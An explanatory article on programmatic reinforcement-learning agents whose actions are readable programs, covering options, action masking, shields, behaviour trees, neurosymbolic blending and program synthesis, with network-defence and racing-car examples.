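# Programmatic agents with symbolic action spaces in safety-critical autonomous systems

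## Agents that act by running programs

A programmatic agent is an autonomous system whose decision rule or actions are programs that people can read. It typically calls a named routine, such as "isolate this host" or "hold formation", and the routine computes the numbers that a conventional learned controller would send directly to a motor, valve or router. Research on such agents has grown since 2018 within reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards, but giving machines a set of named actions dates back to robot planning around 1970.

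Much of the interest in these agents comes from safety-critical work, where a wrong action can injure people or cut off a service they depend on. The usual alternative is a neural network trained by trial and error, whose behaviour depends on many numerical weights that nobody can read. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, call the lack of rigorous guarantees for such networks a major barrier to deployment. Programs seem to offer a way around this barrier because engineers have long experience of reading code, testing it and proving that it has certain properties.

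### The decision problem

Neural and programmatic agents face the same formal problem, the Markov decision process. At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment, *s*, and takes an action, *a*. One step later, it receives a numerical reward, *r*, and the environment enters a new state, *s′*. The function *p*(*s′*, *r* | *s*, *a*) gives the probability of each combination of next state and reward. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the state must contain everything about the past that matters for the future.

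A policy, written π, is the rule by which the agent picks an action from what it observes. The agent's designers want the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the sum of all future rewards, each discounted by how far off it lies:

$$\pi^{*}=\arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{k}R_{k+1}\right]$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward that arrives ten steps later than another counts for about a third as much. Π is the class of policies under consideration, and *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2025) uses it to distinguish the two kinds of agent. If Π is a neural network architecture, each setting of the weights is one policy. If Π is a programming language, each program in the language is one policy. Programs can also be members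 of the action set, and much of the confusion in this field comes from conflating these two roles.

For example, an agent might defend a company's servers against a botnet, a group of hijacked machines that floods the servers with traffic until customers can't get through. The state might include the traffic volume (say, 2,300 packets per second) and the share of time the servers respond (say, 22%). The reward might be one point for every second the servers respond, minus a penalty for every customer the agent blocks by mistake.

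That reward rightly does not specify how the defender should stop a flood. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook on reinforcement learning, Sutton and Barto advise designers to use the reward to express what they want achieved, not how to achieve it. A chess program that earns points for capturing pieces, for example, may learn to capture pieces and lose the game. A security engineer's knowledge of floods must therefore be given to the agent in some other way, such as through programs.

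### Raw controls and symbolic actions

The formalism does not specify how large or small an action should be. Sutton and Barto's examples range from setting the voltage on a robot arm's motor to deciding to go to graduate school. In an exercise about driving, they ask whether the actions are the movements of the pedals and wheel, the torques on the tyres, the twitches of the driver's muscles, or the choice of where to go. They leave the answer open and describe such choices as "more art than science". The formalism therefore gives no reason to prefer named programs over raw numbers as actions, and the case for programs has to rest on evidence.

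A raw control is a value that goes more or less directly to a device: a steering angle, a motor voltage, a fraction of packets to drop. A symbolic action is a program with a name, inputs and a defined effect. Hu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Tapas are free!*, give their network defender four of these. Observe monitors traffic, Defend applies countermeasures such as filtering and rate limiting, Validate checks whether a suspected threat is real, and Alert calls in a human. Their smallest simulated network has 40 machines sending traffic, 30 of them customers and 10 of them bots. Faced with a flood there, a defender with raw controls and a defender with symbolic actions might produce the following:

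```
Raw output:    [0.02, 0.97, 0.00, 0.91, ...]   (40 numbers, one per sender)
Program call:  Defend(rate_limit=500, blacklist_threshold=0.8)
```

The 40 numbers are invented examples, each giving the fraction of one sender's packets that the router should discard. The two settings in the program call come from a log that Hu and colleagues published. An engineer on duty can quickly see what the call is for and which settings to question. To interpret the list of fractions, the engineer would need a table of senders and would still have to guess at the reasons. But the router still has to discard particular packets from particular machines. That low-level control is now in the body of Defend, so anyone who wants to know which customers lost their connection must look there.

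An early account of symbolic actions, *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970), describes a planning program for a robot that moved around rooms and pushed boxes. Each of the program's "operators" has a name with parameters, a precondition and a list of effects. For example, the precondition for pushing an object from one place to another is that the robot and the object are both at the starting place. After the robot goes from *a* to *x*, the planner deletes the fact "robot at *a*" from its model of the world and adds "robot at *x*". The planner searches for a chain of operators that leads from the present model to one in which the goal holds.

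Nilsson and Fikes asked readers to distinguish an operator, which is a description used in planning, from its routine, which is the program that makes the robot move. A plan whose descriptions fit together perfectly can still fail because a box jams in a doorway. Defend can fail in a similar way. It might be described as keeping every sender within the rate limit while a bug in its routine lets some exceed it.

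Fixed routines also limit what an agent can do. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), which covers programs as robot policies, describes an experiment by Yu and colleagues in which a language model set the parameters of a reward and a conventional optimiser then computed the robot's movements. This method solved 90% of the tasks, while a baseline that used ready-made control routines as its interface solved 50%. In tests by Fu and colleagues, performance rose when designers supplied higher-level routines and fell as they removed them. Much of a programmatic agent's competence may therefore come from the people who wrote its library of routines.

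### Languages that restrict what a program can do

Most programmatic agents use a domain-specific language rather than a full general-purpose language such as Python. A domain-specific language is a small language whose grammar fixes what programs for one domain can express. Rajabpour and colleagues give the example of Karel, a simulated robot on a grid. Its language has five actions (move, turn left, turn right, put down a marker, pick up a marker), a few tests such as whether the way ahead is clear, and constructions for conditions and loops. One complete policy is "if a marker is present, pick it up and move." Because the grammar allows only the five actions, no program in the language can make Karel do anything else, which is a modest safety property.

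Designing such a language involves a compromise. According to *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the language should be rich enough to express the best policy but simple enough for people to read, tools to verify and algorithms to learn. The method in *DiPRL* (2026) learns strong policies in a language that has only if-else branching, but according to the paper, it may settle on a readable but suboptimal program when the best strategy needs a loop.

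Few of these systems are purely symbolic. "Neurosymbolic" describes any combination of neural networks with explicit programs, rules or logic, which can occur within a single program. In *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026), a policy for operating a desktop computer is a script with ordinary loops and conditions. Some steps are keyboard shortcuts and file operations that run without any model. Others call a neural network to find what to click on the screen, so a reader can't tell from the script alone where those clicks will land.

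### Three arrangements under one name

Researchers use "programmatic" to describe systems with quite different structures. A 2025 workshop at ICML, a machine-learning conference, invited papers on programs as policies and on programs as skill libraries under one heading. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) distinguishes choosing among predefined skills from writing the whole policy as code. Safety also requires distinguishing skills that stay fixed from skills that can be replaced while the agent is in service.

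In the whole-program arrangement, the policy itself is a program, and it runs from sensor reading to control signal. The standard example is the work of Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, on a simulated racing car. Their algorithm found a program for the accelerator that reads only two of the 29 available sensors. If the car is within 0.001 of the centre of the track, on the simulator's scale, the program aims for an engine speed of 0.44; otherwise it aims for 0.40. It then sets the accelerator by a formula that control engineers have used for decades, a weighted sum of the current error, the recent accumulated error and the rate of change:

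$$a = 3.97\,e_t + 0.01\sum_{i} e_i + 48.79\,(h_{t-1}-h_t)$$

Here *h* is the engine speed, *e* is the target minus *h*, and the sum runs over the last five readings. The algorithm used a neural network as a teacher while searching for this program, but the car does not use the neural network when driving. The program still outputs a raw number. A network defender built the same way would be a page of code that reads the traffic figures and computes the 40 fractions directly.

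In the fixed-library arrangement, a policy picks one program from a fixed set based on the current state. In one of the comparison systems that Hu and colleagues test, a neural network chooses among four programs, one for each intent from Observe to Alert. A behaviour tree, which is a hand-written tree of checks and actions, can also make the choice. Programs in such a library often run for many time steps. Reinforcement learning calls this kind of action an option, which consists of a set of states in which it may start, a policy to follow and a condition for stopping. In *Hierarchical Programmatic Option Framework*, an algorithm synthesises the options as readable programs.

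*SDRL* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) is often grouped with these systems, although it reverses the arrangement. A STRIPS-style symbolic planner at the top works from rules written by human experts. Each step of its plan is a subtask, which a deep neural network learns to carry out. In the first room of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the experts' rules yielded 13 possible subtasks, such as going from the middle platform to the lower right ladder without the key. The networks learned ten of them, and the final plan used seven. Lyu and colleagues claim only "task-level interpretability", since people can follow the plan from ladder to key to door but can't see why a network produced a particular jump.

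Hu and colleagues add a layer between the policy and the programs so that the programs can be swapped. Their policy, called the meta-policy, chooses a logical primitive, which is an intent such as Defend that specifies what to achieve but not how. A separate mapping links each primitive to the program that currently implements it. In state *s*, the agent runs the program *M*(π_meta(*s*)), where π_meta is the meta-policy and *M* is the mapping. Defend might mean rate limiting alone at one time and rate limiting with a blacklist at another. Their network defender has two neural parts, the meta-policy and a large language model. The language model rewrites the programs when performance drops but does not make moment-to-moment decisions.

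Hu and colleagues present the separation as a way to keep the policy stable while the programs change. In the formalism, however, the programs are part of the meta-policy's environment, because the meta-policy cannot alter them. Replacing the program behind Defend therefore changes the probabilities of what happens after the agent chooses Defend, so a meta-policy that chose well with the old program may not choose well with the new one.

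Hu and colleagues also used the term "programmatic agents" for agents whose actions are programs. They credit the idea to Lyu and colleagues and to Verma, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*. Neither work quite fits this definition, because the 2019 programs, like those of 2018, are whole policies that output accelerator and steering values, and in the system of Lyu and colleagues neural networks carry out the actions. Evidence about one of these designs does not necessarily apply to the others, which is easy to overlook when they are cited together.

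### The claim and how to test it

Hu and colleagues write that programmatic action spaces provide "superior interpretability, verifiability, and integration of expert knowledge" compared with traditional actions, which makes them well suited to real-world applications. Their only reference for this claim is *Generating Programmatic Solutions*, a tutorial at the NeurIPS conference in December 2024. In its abstract, Lelis, Chen and Sun describe policies that are whole programs and say that these "potentially" improve interpretability and generalisation. The abstract doesn't mention verification, expert knowledge or programs as actions.

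The experiments in the paper by Hu and colleagues do not test the claimed superiority of programs over raw controls. For the network defender, Hu and colleagues measure how long the server stays up, how many bots the defender identifies and how many customers it wrongly flags, but every system in that comparison acts through programs. In a simulated swarm of aircraft, they find that their language model adapts the controls less well without expert knowledge. This finding is relevant to how to brief a language model, but it does not show whether expertise is easier to build into programs than into neural networks.

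The claim that programs are interpretable has to be broken into specific questions before anyone can check it, such as whether people given the program and a state can predict the agent's next action, or spot a fault, more reliably than they could with a neural policy. Verma, Murali and colleagues wrote in 2018 that interpretability is a qualitative measure that experiments cannot easily demonstrate, and in 2026 *DiPRL* still listed interpretability as something to verify for its own programs.

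Programmatic agents improve verifiability if a tool can prove that they satisfy a precise requirement in cases where the same proof is infeasible for a neural policy. A proof about the code of Defend covers only that code. A neural chooser could still call Alert when it should have called Defend, or a language model could later replace the code.

Assessing expert knowledge requires comparing performance, especially in conditions unlike those the agent was designed or trained for. A fair comparison gives both sides the same information. The racing program used only two of 29 sensors because its language and search method favored simple programs. A neural network that receives all 29 is at a disadvantage that may have little to do with being a neural network.

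## How the agent chooses which program to run

An agent with a library of programs repeatedly observes the state, rules out the programs that cannot run now, picks one of the others, and runs that program until it finishes or is interrupted. In the network defender of Hu and colleagues, for example, the meta-policy picks Defend when traffic is abnormal, and the program behind Defend then sets the rate limits.

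How well the agent chooses a program depends on what it can observe. In simulated network defence, it usually sees a list of numbers, such as one bit per machine showing whether a detector has flagged it. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 25 specialists who warned against "magic" observations. A simulator can supply these but a real monitoring system can't. One example is a true list of the machines an attacker controls. An agent trained on such a list would lose its main evidence on a real network.

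### Programs that run for several steps

The standard decision problem assumes that every action lasts one time step. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) extended it to options, which can last many steps. In one example, a robot docks with its battery charger. It may start docking only when the charger is in sight, and it stops when it has docked or lost sight of the charger. An option can also time out. A raw action counts as an option that always stops after one step, so an agent can choose from a single list of raw actions and long programs.

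To choose well, the agent estimates *Q*(*s*, *o*), the return it can expect if it starts option *o* in state *s* and makes the best available choices afterwards. Suppose the option stops after *k* steps in state *s′*. The agent then updates its estimate:

$$Q(s,o)\leftarrow Q(s,o)+\alpha\left[r+\gamma^{k}\max_{o'}Q(s',o')-Q(s,o)\right]$$

Here *r* is the discounted sum of the rewards collected while the program runs, α sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and the maximum is taken over the options available in *s′*. Suppose Defend runs for three steps and collects rewards of 0, 1 and 1. With γ = 0.9, *r* is 0 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71. If the best option in the new state is worth 8, its discounted value is 0.9³ × 8 = 5.83, for a total of 7.54. With an old estimate of 6 and α = 0.5, the new estimate is 6.77. If Defend had taken ten steps, the value of the new state would have been multiplied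 by 0.35 instead of 0.73, so a slower program needs more reward while it runs to reach the same total.

This update uses only the option's start, end, duration and total reward. Sutton and colleagues also give a version that updates the estimates at every step within the option. It can also improve the estimates for options that the agent did not run, if they would have taken the same actions.

Long programs greatly reduce the number of possible action sequences. In CAGE Challenge 2, a public simulated task in which a defender protects an operational server from an attacker, the defender has 145 actions, according to *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023). Sleep and Monitor need no target, and the other 143 are 11 kinds of action aimed at each of 13 machines. The longest episodes last 100 steps, so there are 145¹⁰⁰, or about 10²¹⁶, possible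 sequences. If designers replaced the 145 actions with four programs of five steps each, the defender would make only 20 choices, and the number of sequences would fall to 4²⁰, or about 10¹². Both the smaller number of choices and the smaller number of options contribute to this reduction. Choosing among 145 actions 20 times would give about 10⁴³ sequences, and choosing among four programs 100 times would give about 10⁶⁰. Learning algorithms do not try sequences one by one, so training time does not fall by nearly as much.

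Sutton and colleagues illustrated this saving with a simulated agent that moves around a grid of four rooms. Each of its eight options takes it from anywhere in a room to one of that room's two doorways. When the goal was a doorway, the planner found the best route from every cell in two rounds of calculation. With single-cell moves, two rounds produced accurate values only for cells within two cells of the goal.

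When the goal was in the middle of a room, planning with the doorway options alone could never completely solve the task, because every option ends at a doorway. Adding the single-cell moves back solved the problem and kept much of the speed, though it made the list of choices longer.

The same loss can occur whenever a library replaces raw actions. The best policy that uses only the library may be worse than the best policy overall, and more training won't close that gap. In the example with four programs, the defender can't place a decoy at step 3 and restore a server at step 4 unless one of the programs does exactly that. Hicks and colleagues describe a trade-off in which fine-grained actions make learning harder, but coarse ones remove decisions that a defender may need. They suggest starting with a small version of the problem and gradually making the actions finer.

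### Stopping a program early

An agent that always lets its programs finish can also lose performance. Sutton and colleagues propose that at every step the agent compare the value of continuing the current program with the value of choosing again, and interrupt the program when choosing again is worth more. They prove that this never lowers the expected return, and raises it from any state where the agent has some chance of reaching such an interruption.

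One test used a navigation task with seven landmarks and a controller for travelling to each. An agent that went all the way to each landmark took 600 steps to reach the goal. When it could interrupt a controller and switch to another before reaching the landmark, it took 474. The best possible route in raw moves took 425, so interruption removed almost three quarters of the extra steps caused by the restriction to landmarks.

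The proof assumes that the agent's value estimates are correct and that it can drop a program at any step. Real routines often can't be dropped partway. A half-restored server may be worse than an infected one. Hicks and colleagues note that scanning, isolating and restoring machines can take minutes or longer while the attack continues. In many simulators, each of these actions takes one time step, so agents trained in them never face this problem.

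Waiting for a program to finish could lose the defender many points in CAGE Challenge 2, which deducts 10 points for every step on which the attacker disrupts the operational server. If the disruption began on the second step of an uninterruptible five-step program, the defender could lose 40 points before its next choice. By comparison, the best entrants lost 11 to 14 points in a 100-step episode against the attacker that heads straight for that server.

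### Ruling out programs before the choice

Many actions make sense only in some states. The STRIPS planner used preconditions to specify those states, and an option's set of starting states does the same. In CAGE Challenge 2, the action Remove expels an attacker who has broken into a machine, but it fails if the attacker has gained root access (full control). Some decoys have no effect on machines with the wrong operating system or ports.

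A neural network can respect preconditions through an action mask, a list with a 1 for each action that is available now and a 0 for each one that isn't. The network gives every action a score *z*, and the mask *m* enters the formula that turns scores into probabilities:

$$p_i=\frac{m_i\,e^{z_i}}{\sum_j m_j\,e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the scores are 2 for Remove, 1 for Restore and 0 for Analyse. Without a mask, the agent picks them with probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. If the mask excludes Remove, the probabilities become 0%, 73% and 27%. Programmers usually get the same effect by giving invalid actions a very large negative score, as in the factory scheduler in *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026).

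The mask must use only information that the agent will have in service. A machine's operating system is on record, so a mask can safely exclude decoys that would be useless on that machine. The defender cannot see whether an attacker has root access, so a mask that used this information from the simulator would be another "magic" observation. Hicks and colleagues recommend masks and mention a proposal to derive them from preconditions written in PDDL, a standard language for planning problems.

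The alternative to a mask is to let the agent try invalid actions and subtract a penalty from its reward when it does. *Confessions of a Masked MDP* (2026) objects that this mixes whether an action is allowed, which is certain, with how well things went, which is a noisy signal. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) identifies a more specific harm, which arises because a network uses the same internal features in many states. When the network learns that an action is invalid in the states it has visited, it also becomes less likely to use that action in unvisited states where the action is valid. For example, a defender that learned not to restore clean machines might become less likely to restore infected ones.

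In *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Huang and Ontañón (2020) justified masks theoretically by showing that the learning updates remain correct on average. They also found that masks matter more as the number of invalid actions grows. The benefit is hard to see in CAGE Challenge 2. Over 100 steps against the direct attacker, the one entrant listed with a mask scored about the same as an unmasked entrant with the same learning algorithm, although the two may have differed in other ways.

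Training never adjusts an action's score while a mask excludes that action, so the network does not learn to avoid it. For safety, operators must therefore keep the mask in place after training, and an error in the mask can make the agent choose the wrong action.

A mask can also exclude actions that are possible but dangerous. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, uses the term "shield" for any module that rejects or alters unsafe actions before they take effect. The software in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calculates the risk of every action in every state from a model of the environment, then masks the actions whose risk exceeds a threshold such as 1%. In a test on slippery ground beside lava, agents with the shield had few accidents, while an agent without it reached a reasonable reward but kept having accidents throughout training. However, the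 mask will not account for hazards missing from the model.

Sometimes a mask rules out every action. *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a lane-changing system that switches to adaptive cruise control when this happens. A network defender would need a similar default, such as Alert.

### Behaviour trees

A mask applies only when the agent chooses a program, but the conditions that justified the choice can change while the program runs. Behaviour trees handle this by rechecking the conditions many times a second. According to *A Survey of Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (Iovino, Scukins and colleagues, 2020), computer-game programmers invented behaviour trees and roboticists later adopted them.

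The root of the tree sends a signal, called a tick, at a fixed frequency. The tick travels down through control nodes to the leaves, which are either checks or actions. Every node that receives a tick immediately returns a status of Success, Failure or Running to its parent.

| Node | What it does when ticked | Success | Failure | Running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence | Ticks its children from left to right until one returns Failure or Running | All children succeed | A child fails | A child is running |
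| Selector (or fallback) | Ticks its children from left to right until one returns Success or Running | A child succeeds | All children fail | A child is running |
| Parallel | Ticks all *N* children at once | At least *M* succeed | More than *N* − *M* fail | Otherwise |
| Check | Tests a fact | The fact is true | The fact is false | Never |
| Action | Runs a program | The program has finished | The program can't finish | The program is under way |

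A sequence suits steps that depend on each other, and a selector suits alternative ways of reaching the same goal. A parallel node with three children and *M* = 2 succeeds once two children have succeeded and fails once two have failed. The following small tree, an invented example, uses the four intents of Hu and colleagues' network defender except Observe:

```
Selector (root)
  1. Check:  Is incoming traffic normal?
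  2. Sequence
       2a. Selector
             Check:  Has an attack been confirmed?
             Action: Validate
       2b. Action: Defend
  3. Action: Alert
```

Suppose that a flood begins. On the first tick, the root ticks the traffic check, which returns Failure, so the root goes on to the sequence. The sequence ticks the inner selector. Its check also fails, because nobody has confirmed an attack yet, so it ticks Validate. Validate starts work and returns Running, which the inner selector passes to the sequence and the sequence passes to the root. Defend and Alert receive no tick and do nothing. The table follows the tree through three more ticks:

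| Tick | Event | Leaves ticked, in order | Root |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The flood begins | Traffic normal: Failure. Attack confirmed: Failure. Validate: Running | Running |
| 2 | Validate confirms the attack | Traffic normal: Failure. Attack confirmed: Failure. Validate: Success. Defend: Running | Running |
| 3 | The filters reach their limit | Traffic normal: Failure. Attack confirmed: Success. Defend: Failure. Alert: Running | Running |
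| 4 | The flood ends | Traffic normal: Success | Success |

*Behavior Trees in Robot Control Systems* (Ögren and Sprague, 2022) gives three basic reasons to stop an activity: it succeeds, it fails, or an outside event makes it inappropriate. All three occur here. Validate succeeds, Defend fails, and Alert stops when the flood ends because the fourth tick does not reach it.

This ability to interrupt depends on the Running status and on restarting from the root at every tick. Iovino and colleagues note that if the tree were ticked only after an action ended, the agent would have to finish its current task before it could react to a fire alarm. Each action must still return a status promptly and stop cleanly when the ticks stop.

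Small details of a tree can change its behaviour. If the first check tested whether the servers were responding, a successful Defend would make that check true. The next tick would stop there, Defend would switch off, and the flood would return. The check for a confirmed attack also matters, because a sequence ticks its earlier children again every time. Without a record of the confirmation, the tree would run Validate over and over.

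Trees are attractive mainly because an engineer can find the reason for an action by reading up the branch. Ögren and Sprague show this with a robot that moves towards an object to get near it, so that it can grip the object and bring it to its goal. The explicit structure also makes trees easier to verify by model checking and to evolve with algorithms for network defence. A standard selector tries its children in a fixed order, but some variants reorder them by estimated usefulness or by how often each has succeeded. This makes the agent more flexible, but the diagram no longer shows which child it will try first.

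### Where to put a neural network

A designer can use a neural network to choose the program, or put one inside a leaf to carry out the chosen action. Hu and colleagues' defender uses a network to choose among programs written in ordinary code, so an engineer can read what Defend will do but not why the agent picked it. If a hand-written tree or planner chooses a leaf that contains a network, the engineer can't read what the leaf will do next, only why it has control. Iovino and colleagues report that designers can add an unreliable learned subtree and still guarantee some properties of the whole tree.

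Several entrants in CAGE Challenge 2 used neural networks for both the selector and the defenders it chose from. The selector identified the attacker and handed control to the defender trained against that attacker. An observer could see little beyond which defender was active.

Lyu and colleagues provide an early result for networks in the leaves. Their symbolic planner orders subtasks, and deep networks carry them out. Each subtask becomes an option. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, for instance, the option for fetching the key can start on any screen where the character is at the lower left ladder without the key, and it stops when the character has the key. A third component, the meta-controller, tracks how often each network succeeds. In this game, a subtask added a penalty of 100 points to a plan if its success rate over the last 100 attempts was below 90%, and 10 points otherwise. The planner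 then used these learned penalties to look for a better plan.

Clearing the first room takes more than 200 raw actions and earns 400 points. The system reached this score after about 1.5 million samples, while a hierarchical learner without a symbolic planner did not reach it reliably after about 2.5 million. This comparison does not isolate the effect of planning, because the experts also supplied the locations and rules, and Lyu and colleagues attribute part of the advantage to subtasks that were easier to learn. One network learned to reach the rotating skull but later lost the skill, and the planner dropped that subtask.

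The other experiment tested the planner without deep networks. A taxi on a 5 × 5 grid could deliver a passenger and collect a coupon worth 10 points. Over ten successive tasks, the reward for delivery fell from 50 in steps of 5. From the eighth task onwards, the best plan was to collect the coupon and ignore the passenger. The system switched to this plan, but two comparison methods, including a planner whose fixed goal was delivery, kept to their old routes.

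Shindo, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *BlendRL*, let rules and a network influence the same action. Their agents play Atari games with two policies. The neural policy reads the pixels, and the logic policy applies weighted rules to a list of detected objects, such as "go right if the ladder is to the right on the same floor". A blending module sets the weight β of the neural policy:

$$\pi(s)=\beta\,\pi_{\text{neural}}(s)+(1-\beta)\,\pi_{\text{logic}}(s)$$

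If the logic policy gives "up" a probability of 0.9, the neural policy gives it 0.1, and β is 0.8, then the agent goes up with probability 0.26. The blending module can itself consist of readable rules. In *Kangaroo*, where the player climbs ladders past monkeys, these rules give more weight to the neural policy when a monkey or a thrown coconut is close, and to the logic policy when nothing is nearby. Agents with readable blending rules earned about twice the return of agents with a neural blending module.

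| Average score | *Kangaroo* | *Seaquest* | *Donkey Kong* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network alone (PPO) | 790 | 837 | 2,080 |
| Logic alone (NUDGE) | 3,058 | 64 | 122 |
| BlendRL | 12,619 | 4,204 | 3,541 |
| Human | 2,739 | 4,425 | 7,320 |

The scores for *Kangaroo* and *Donkey Kong* need to be interpreted cautiously because Shindo and colleagues changed both games so that the first stage repeats, and removed falling coconuts from *Kangaroo*. In *Seaquest*, a submarine game they left unchanged, the mixture scored five times as much as the neural network they trained.

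The *Seaquest* result also shows that a missing action can lower an agent's score. Shindo and colleagues deliberately left shooting out of the rules they gave both the mixed agent and the logic-only agent. The logic-only agent scored 64 points, while random play scores 216. In the mixed agent, the network learned to shoot, which made up for the missing rules.

This division of labour is awkward for safety-critical work because the readable rules mostly govern routine operation, and the unreadable network takes over when danger is close. An engineer can see that the handover will happen but can't read what the agent will do after it, when a mistake would do the most harm.

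### When the symbols are wrong

Rules, masks and checks depend on software that turns sensor readings into facts such as "a monkey is close". Lyu and colleagues assumed such software was available and wrote their own code to locate the character, ladders and skull on the screen. To test what happens when this software fails, Shindo and colleagues hid each detected object from trained agents with a probability of between 10% and 50%. Performance dropped substantially, partly because the blending module missed nearby enemies and left the logic policy in control. In *Seaquest*, which has many enemies, the agents also survived for much less time. Shindo and colleagues expect that training with such noise would make the agents more robust, but did not test this.

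Correct rules do not protect against this kind of error. In the small tree above, a faulty traffic monitor that always reported normal traffic would make the first check succeed on every tick, so neither Defend nor Alert would ever run, even though the tree was working as designed.

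## How the programs are written

Experts can write an agent's programs by hand, a search algorithm can assemble them from a grammar, gradient descent can train a differentiable version that is later converted to code, or a language model can write them from a task description. Most research on the automatic methods concerns whole-program policies, which map sensor readings directly to controls. The same methods could in principle produce a single routine for a library, such as the body of Defend.

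### Writing by hand

An expert uses knowledge of the domain to choose the program's structure and set its constants, then adjusts the constants in tests. This method needs no training data and may not need a simulator, and the expert can explain every line. The drawbacks are the labour, which must be repeated for every new task, and often the program's performance.

Verma and colleagues included a hand-written controller in their 2019 racing experiments. It never crashed on any of five tracks, but its best lap on one of them took 313 seconds. A trained neural network typically lapped that track in 79 seconds but crashed in 24% of trials. The hand-written controller was deliberately basic, so the comparison understates what a skilled engineer could achieve.

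More elaborate hand-written systems can also fall short. Task and motion planning means deciding what a robot should do and how it should move, for example which obstacle to shift first and where to grip it. Merler, Li and colleagues (2026) tested hand-written planners for this problem in *Coding Agents for Generalized Task and Motion Planning Problems*. Specialists had written the symbolic facts, the operators, the motion skills and the routines that propose grips and positions. Such planners existed for only 16 of the 28 simulated environments, and on those 16 they solved an average of 47% of problems within a one-minute limit.

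### Copying a neural teacher

Searching for a program by trial and error is difficult because changing a single symbol can turn a good driver into one that crashes. The reward therefore gives little indication of which change to try next. In 2018, Verma and colleagues proposed searching for a program that imitates a neural network that can already drive. Their method, neurally directed program search (NDPS), takes a simulator, the trained network and a grammar. For the racing car, the grammar was in essence:

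```
E ::= C  |  if B then E else E
B ::= c0 + c1*peek(h1,-1) + ... + ck*peek(hm,-1) > 0
      |  B and B  |  B or B
C ::= c1*P + c2*I + c3*D
P ::= peek(target - h, -1)
I ::= fold(+, target - h)
D ::= peek(h,-2) - peek(h,-1)
```

The sign `::=` means "can become", and a vertical bar separates alternatives. The letter `h` stands for the recent readings of one sensor, `peek(h,-1)` for the latest reading and `peek(h,-2)` for the one before it. `fold` adds up the last five values, and the `c`s are constants that the search must find.

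Every program begins as the symbol E. To reach the accelerator program described earlier, E becomes "if B then E else E". B becomes "B and B", so that the test can limit the car's position on both sides, and each remaining E becomes a controller C. With the controllers abbreviated, the result is:

```
if   0.001 - position > 0  and  0.001 + position > 0
then hold engine speed at 0.44
else hold engine speed at 0.40
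```

The car slows slightly when it drifts from the centre line. The grammar already contains much of the expertise, because every C is a standard engineering controller and the search only determines how many to use, when to switch between them and what constants to give them.

The search runs as follows:

1. The network drives a lap, and the algorithm records the sensor readings and the network's actions.
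2. The algorithm generates programs that roughly reproduce those actions, tries them in the simulator and keeps the one with the highest reward.
3. The chosen program drives a lap. For every set of readings it encounters, the algorithm asks the network for its action and adds the pair to the record.
4. The algorithm generates variants of the program, shorter ones first, tunes their constants and keeps the variant whose outputs are closest to the network's.
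5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the reward stops improving.

Step 3 is needed because a half-finished program makes mistakes that the network doesn't. It may steer towards a wall, and recordings of the network's laps don't show how to get away from one. When Verma and colleagues left this step out, the search found no program within its twelve-hour limit that could finish a race. The search also failed when they replaced the racing grammar with their general policy language. Without the network as a teacher, the search found a slow program for the easier of two tracks and none for the harder one.

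The if-statement mattered much less. Removing it from the grammar changed the lap time on the easier track from 61.56 to 61.60 seconds, and Verma and colleagues treat differences of less than a second as noise. On the harder track, removing it added about six seconds.

The main weakness of imitation is that the programming language may be unable to express what the teacher does. Rajabpour and colleagues call this the representation gap. Suppose a network takes five bends at five different speeds, while the program has only two speed targets. The program with the smallest total error will use compromise speeds, and it may enter the sharpest bend too fast and crash, even if it matches the network closely on average. In the 2018 experiment, the network lapped the two tracks in 54 and 110 seconds, and the best programs took 62 and 159.

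The 2019 method, called PROPEL, reduces this gap by keeping the teacher close to the program. It starts with a program π and trains a neural network *f* to add a small correction:

$$h(s)=\pi(s)+\lambda f(s)$$

The program stays fixed during this training, and a small λ limits how far the combined policy *h* can move from it. The algorithm then searches for a new program that imitates *h* and repeats the cycle. Because each *h* is only a slight improvement on the last program, the language is more likely to be able to express it.

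Verma and colleagues prove a limit on how much more the programs from *T* rounds cost, on average, than the best program in the language, where a high cost corresponds to a low reward. For some constant *C*, the expected excess is at most:

$$C\left(\beta+\sigma\sqrt{\epsilon+1/T}\right)$$

Here σ measures the noise in the network's training signal, β its systematic bias, and ε the error in each imitation. More rounds shrink 1/*T* but not ε or β, so poor imitation limits the final result, although the errors do not build up from round to round. The proof assumes that the cost is a convex function of the policy, so the search cannot get stuck at a policy that is only locally best. Real driving tasks may not meet that condition.

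The table gives the median best lap in seconds over 25 trials, with the share of trials that crashed in brackets. A dash means more than half crashed.

| Track | Hand-written start | Neural network | NDPS | PROPEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track | 313 (0%) | 79 (24%) | 108 (24%) | 94 (4%) |
| E-Road | 323 (0%) | 90 (28%) | 127 (28%) | 119 (4%) |
| Aalborg | 244 (0%) | 101 (40%) | 163 (40%) | 147 (12%) |
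| Ruudskogen | 340 (0%) | – (68%) | – (68%) | 125 (16%) |
| Alpine-2 | 403 (0%) | – (92%) | – (92%) | 257 (16%) |

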